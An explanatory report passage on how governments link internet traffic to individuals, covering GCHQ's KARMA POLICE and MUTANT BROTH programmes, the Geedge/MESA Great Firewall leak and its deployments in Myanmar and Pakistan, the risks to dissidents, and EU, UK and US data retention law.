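Gallagher reports that in 2009 analysts used KARMA POLICE to study people who listened to radio stations over the internet. They drew on nearly seven million records, gathered over three months, on more than 200,000 people in 185 countries. They picked out stations that broadcast recitations from the Quran and identified some listeners' accounts on Skype, Yahoo and Facebook. They then chose one listener in Egypt to profile and examined his other browsing, which included YouTube, a website about Islam and a pornographic site. Gallagher mentions no reason for suspecting him other than his choice of station.

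GCHQ also used MUTANT BROTH to find employees of companies it wanted to hack. Analysts entered IP addresses belonging to the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom and used the cookies to find the Google, Yahoo and LinkedIn accounts of three engineers. The agency then infected the engineers' computers with malware.

GCHQ's rules treated the name of a website as metadata and the rest of a page's address as content. Analysts could search metadata about people in Britain without further authorisation if they entered a short justification, because the agency considered metadata less intrusive than content. TLS usually leaves the server name readable, so the spread of encrypted websites did not end this kind of record.

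*GCHQ built browsing profiles on every Internet user* (2015), a message to an internet standards mailing list, quotes a 2011 report in which GCHQ and NSA staff warned that encryption "threatens our ability to do effective target discovery/development". Encryption hid the cookies, and an agency that can no longer read them has more reason to try statistical linking, but these documents are too old to show whether GCHQ did so.

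GCHQ declined to answer The Intercept's specific questions but said that its work was authorised, necessary and proportionate, and subject to rigorous oversight. In one of the leaked documents, the agency noted that Britain had "a light oversight regime" compared with the United States.

### What leaked from Geedge and MESA

The activist group Enlace Hacktivista published the second leak, about 600 GB of files, on 11 September 2025. In *Geedge & MESA Leak*, Wu calls it the largest leak of internal documents in the history of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. The files came from Geedge and from MESA (Massive Effective Stream Analysis), a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering. Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall, co-founded Geedge in 2018 and became its chief scientist. Much of Geedge's staff came from MESA.

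The total size is a little misleading because an archive of software packages made up about four-fifths of it, as Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues found in *Geedge Cases*. The rest includes source code, internal documents and the tickets in which Geedge's staff discussed faults and customers' requests.

A group of organisations had worked on more than 100,000 of the documents for most of a year before the public release. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) names its partners as InterSecLab, Justice For Myanmar, the Tor Project and four news organisations: Paper Trail Media, Der Standard, Follow the Money and The Globe and Mail. InterSecLab, which studied the technical side, found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and with a fifth country that InterSecLab could not identify. Geedge also worked on systems in China, including Xinjiang,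 Fujian and Jiangsu.

Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, used the leaked code to build and run a copy of Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway (TSG). They found quirks in its traffic handling that let outsiders recognise it on a live network. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* that the TSG's behaviour matched one of the three known Great Firewall systems that send false DNS answers. This is good evidence that the leaked code resembles equipment in daily use.

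### Lists of server names

Sheffey and colleagues searched the leak for anything that looked like a domain name and found 6.9 million that worked. Several of the files with the most censored domains were lists of server names from TLS connections. Two of these files have Geedge's code for Ethiopia in their names, which suggest that they rank the top 2 million and top 1.2 million server names. Another file's name probably refers to Xinjiang. The lists don't seem to come from public rankings of popular sites, and the researchers believe someone compiled them from network taps.

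If so, someone collected server names from real traffic on a very large scale. But these files are rankings of how popular each name was, not destination profiles. Whoever compiled them didn't need to keep a record of who made each connection.

The researchers also tested whether networks block connections by server name. From Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria, they tried 25 times to open a TLS connection to each domain and watched for connections that broke off during the handshake. By this test, Pakistan blocked 113,796 of the domains and Myanmar 3,131. Filters in both countries evidently read the server name as a connection opens. The tests don't show which company made the filters or whether the filters store what they read.

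### Following individuals

*Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), by the activist group Justice For Myanmar, describes how TSG equipment records traffic in Myanmar. The group campaigns against the military government, but it bases this part of the report on leaked network diagrams, installation lists and test records. According to these documents, the equipment is in 26 data centres belonging to 13 telecoms companies.

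In the data centre, a device on the optical fibre copies all passing traffic to the TSG equipment, which analyses, filters and logs it. The records go to servers built to search large amounts of data. Staff at two command centres, in Yangon and the capital, Naypyidaw, can access the records remotely. Geedge advertises that TSG can decrypt some TLS traffic. Where it can't, the system collects metadata and analyses the user's online behaviour.

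According to Justice For Myanmar, the system can track individuals' traffic and locate mobile subscribers in real time by the cell their phone is using. One of the companies, Frontiir, denied having Geedge hardware on its premises, but InterSecLab and Justice For Myanmar both reject the denial, citing the leak. The owner of another, ATOM, would neither confirm nor deny that such systems exist. A law of January 2025 also requires internet providers in Myanmar to store user data for up to three years.

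Pakistan has two surveillance systems, one of them from Geedge. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) explains that telecoms companies have to install the other, the Lawful Intercept Management System, which uses German software and monitoring centres from a company in the United Arab Emirates. Its operators can listen to calls, locate phones and see which sites someone visits, even when the connection is encrypted. Without encryption, they can also see the exact page. The system can monitor more than four million people at once, about 2% of the population.

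The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority runs the other system, a national firewall that Geedge supplied. Using the national identity register, the firewall can show who visited a website, and from which phone and SIM card. According to the leaked documents, the equipment is at telephone exchanges and where international cables enter the country, so it can observe a large share of foreign traffic.

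Geedge tested a tool named Cyber Narrator in Xinjiang. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* reports that the tool analyses people's behaviour and can draw a graph of their relationships from their contacts, online groups, apps and the websites they visit. The project also included alerts for when a chosen person entered a particular area, changed SIM cards or used a tool to get around censorship. In the Myanmar files, software of the same name has the narrower purpose of finding the addresses of proxy servers that evade blocking. Some customers may therefore not have received the features that Geedge tested in Xinjiang.

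OSnews' *China is selling its Great Firewall censorship tools to countries* quotes InterSecLab's list of what Geedge's products can do. The list includes identifying people who use VPNs or visit particular sites, and giving each user a reputation score based on their online activity. It doesn't show how often any government has used these capabilities.

### Whether anyone uses a learned linking model

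The leaks document operations, installed equipment and features under test, while SIAMHAN comes from a published experiment. The table shows how each system links traffic to people.

| System | What connects the traffic to a person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MUTANT BROTH, Britain | Account names in intercepted cookies | Internal documents on real operations |
| Geedge equipment, Myanmar | Mobile subscriber records and cell locations | Installation lists, network diagrams and tests |
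| Geedge firewall, Pakistan | Phone, SIM card and identity register | Leaked documents on capabilities |
| Cyber Narrator, Xinjiang | Contacts, groups, apps and websites | Leaked documents on a test project |
| SIAMHAN | A learned distance between two addresses | Published experiment with about 500 test users |

None of these accounts of the leaks describes a government using a learned model to decide whether two client addresses belong to the same user. Cyber Narrator comes closest, because it also builds graphs from the sites people visit, but its graphs connect people who know each other rather than addresses that one person used.

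Cui and colleagues, who designed SIAMHAN, worked at the same institute as MESA. This is a reason to look for a connection, but it does not show that MESA, Geedge or any government deployed the model. Research institutes house many separate projects, and the team published its work openly at an international conference.

Global Voices also reports that Geedge shared data about its customers' internet users with students at MESA, so researchers there may have had access to real traffic from several countries. This doesn't show what they did with it.

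A government that controls the internet providers has little need for such a model at home because it can use their customer records. Statistical linking would be more useful to an agency that taps foreign cables and has no access to subscriber records, or for following someone who moves to a network that keeps no such records. These agencies rarely publish their methods, so the lack of public evidence is a weaker reason to doubt that they use statistical linking than to doubt that the systems in the Geedge leak do.

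### What linking means for the people watched

For someone who opposes a government, a correct match may be as dangerous as a wrong one. Suppose a ministry employee contacts a newspaper from a café, and an observer links the café's IP address to one the employee used at home. The observer then has a suspect without reading any messages. The newspaper can protect what its source sends, but it can't stop the source's phone from contacting the same unusual set of servers in both places.

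According to documents reported by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK and cited by Justice For Myanmar, the telecoms company Telenor handed over the traffic data of 1,300 mobile customers in Myanmar or blocked their phones after the coup of February 2021. Of these customers, 500 were at immediate risk of arrest. The military government had said that it would use information from Telenor to imprison people for three to seven years. Justice For Myanmar also links data on phone use and location to the arrest and later execution of two democracy activists, known as Jimmy and Phyo Zeyar Thaw.

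These cases show that a government may need little information before it acts. They involved ordinary telephone records, so they aren't evidence of what TLS traffic adds. In the same country, nearly 1,500 people were under arrest or had faced arrest between 2022 and 2024 for posts against the military on Facebook, TikTok and Telegram.

In Pakistan, people may have no chance to challenge such surveillance. Amnesty International reports that senior intelligence officers have had unlimited access to the interception system since 2024 without needing a warrant. Court records contain no sign that anyone ever obtained the warrants that another Pakistani law requires. Journalists and activists who expect constant monitoring may stop contacting people or reading certain sites, even when nobody is looking at their records.

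Most people in a bulk database have done nothing to attract attention, and the Belgacom engineers became targets only because of where they worked. Zuckerman, a media researcher whom Gallagher interviewed, pointed out that weeks or months of website visit records can reveal someone's beliefs, politics and sexual preferences, even though a single record may reveal little.

Searching a whole network with a model like SIAMHAN would return thousands of wrong matches. An agency would presumably shorten that list by other means, but a few false links could remain. In a system that gives people reputation scores, somebody else's single visit to a banned site, wrongly linked to a person, could lower that person's score without any official deciding to do so. If the agency keeps its methods secret, that person can't find or prove the mistake.

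Mistakes happen even with exact records. In his report for 2016, Stanley Burnton, who oversaw the use of communications data in Britain, described how errors in tracing IP addresses had led police to innocent people's homes during child abuse investigations. Investigators could at least recheck the address and time to find out what had gone wrong. A learned model outputs a distance between two lists of numbers, which is much harder to check.

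### The case for lawful investigation

Police investigating online crime often have only an IP address to start from. If they seize a server that distributed images of child abuse, its logs may show which IP addresses connected and when. An internet provider can match an address and time to a subscriber if it still has the record, but if it has deleted the record, the investigation may end there. The EU's Court of Justice, which has struck down several data retention laws, accepts that an IP address may be the only means of identifying someone who commits a crime online.

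Linking could help investigators when a suspect changes IP address or moves between networks. They could treat the result as a lead to check against other records, not as proof. Linking is most defensible when they already have a specific crime, a short list of candidates and permission from someone independent. It is much harder to defend when used to search a whole population for people who seem suspicious, because almost everyone in that population will be innocent.

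Governments can use the same equipment for ordinary investigations and for surveillance like that in Myanmar. Geedge's project in Jiangsu was for detecting scams, a problem most governments would want to solve. The main difference between the two uses is the law on who may search the records, for what reason and with whose approval.

### IP addresses and data retention in the EU

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data means information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, for example through an online identifier. In the Breyer case of 2016, the Court of Justice held that a visitor's changing IP address is personal data for a website operator that stores it, if the operator has legal means of having the visitor identified with the help of the internet provider's records.

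Whether data counts as personal can therefore depend on who holds it. In September 2025, in a case involving the EU's Single Resolution Board, the Court confirmed that data without names may be personal for an organisation that can restore the names, but not for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data.

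Address linking makes that test harder to apply. A list of temporary addresses may look anonymous to a company that has no subscriber records, but if the company can link the addresses, a single login may make the whole linked group information about an identifiable person. Under the GDPR's preamble, organisations should consider the technology available at the time, so better linking methods could bring more traffic data under the law.

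A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the confidentiality of communications and their traffic data. Providers must generally erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need it to carry the communication, with exceptions for purposes such as billing. Governments can make further exceptions to fight crime or protect national security.

The EU once required every provider to keep certain data for between six months and two years. The Court of Justice struck down that directive in 2014, and no common rule has replaced it. National laws differ, within limits that the Court has set in later rulings:

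- Governments may not require providers to keep everyone's traffic and location data as a general measure against crime.
- They may do so for a limited time if the country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.
- They may require general retention of the IP addresses assigned to users. In a 2024 ruling on French copyright enforcement, the Court allowed this even for less serious offences, if providers store the data in a way that prevents anyone from drawing precise conclusions about people's private lives.

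The second condition also applies to automated analysis of everyone's traffic data. In a 2020 ruling, the Court noted that such analysis always involves some errors, so it required a human to re-examine each positive result before the authorities take any measure against the person. The case concerned a French system for detecting terrorist threats, but the requirement fits learned linking well. Re-examination only helps if the reviewer has other evidence to compare with the model's output.

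The Commission wants to return to common rules. It published a plan for police access to data in June 2025, consulted the public on retention that summer, and planned to follow with a proposal in 2026. Any new law would have to respect the Court's limits, because they rest on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one EU country order a provider in another to hand over or preserve data. For most traffic data, an order to hand it over needs a judge's approval and must concern a sufficiently serious offence. The regulation covers only data that providers already have and doesn't require them to start keeping more.

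### Britain's internet connection records

Britain has gone further than the EU in requiring providers to record which sites people contact. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can, with a judicial commissioner's approval, order a provider to keep internet connection records for up to 12 months. These records show which internet services a device connected to and when. They may include a website's name but not the individual pages, a distinction similar to the one GCHQ once made between metadata and content. Twelve months of these records would amount to a destination profile linked to the customer's name.

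Until 2024, investigators generally needed to know whom they were looking for, or which service an unknown person had used and at what time. An amending Act passed in April 2024 allows the intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency to ask which people or devices used one or more specified services during a specified period. They can do this for national security or serious crime, to find suspects whom nobody has yet identified. The Home Office reported that, in an earlier trial, records of visits to sites with child abuse images had led mostly to people previously unknown to the police.

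This search for unknown suspects has a similar aim to user discovery, but an investigator writes the rule used to search the records, for example that a device must have contacted two particular services in the same week. Such a rule is easier to explain in court than a learned distance. But the search still returns everyone who meets the rule for an innocent reason, and a broad rule could return a great many of them.

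The 2016 Act also replaced the legal powers behind KARMA POLICE. Warrants for bulk interception now need a judicial commissioner's approval as well as a minister's. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights found that the old system had violated the right to privacy because it lacked adequate safeguards. The court did not accept that collecting communications data in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content. The agency had used that argument to justify letting analysts search the data so freely.

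### US rules for internet providers

No general federal law in the United States requires internet providers to keep records of the sites their customers visit. Investigators seeking permission to obtain records a provider already has can ask it to preserve them for 90 days, and can extend this by another 90.

The permission investigators need depends on the data. A subpoena, which doesn't always require a judge, is enough for a subscriber's name and assigned network addresses. For other stored records that don't include the content of communications, they usually need a court order based on specific facts that make the records relevant to an investigation. To record addressing information as traffic passes, they need a different order, which the court must issue if the government certifies that the information is likely to be relevant.

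In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history, even though the phone company holds the records. The Court called its decision narrow and did not decide whether a long record of website visits deserves the same protection. Like location history, such a record can reveal far more as a whole than any single entry does.

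US internet providers face fewer restrictions than those in the EU. In 2016, the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules that would have required providers to get customers' consent before using or sharing their browsing history. Congress cancelled the rules in 2017, before they took full effect, and barred the agency from adopting substantially similar ones. Some states have their own rules. Maine, for example, requires internet providers to get consent before they use or sell such data.

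Federal law also bars a provider from volunteering its customers' records to the police, except in cases such as emergencies, but lets it give private companies records that don't include the content of communications. A company that isn't a communications provider can often resell that data, including to a government agency. The buyer might then receive addresses and destinations without names, which is the kind of data that linking methods need.
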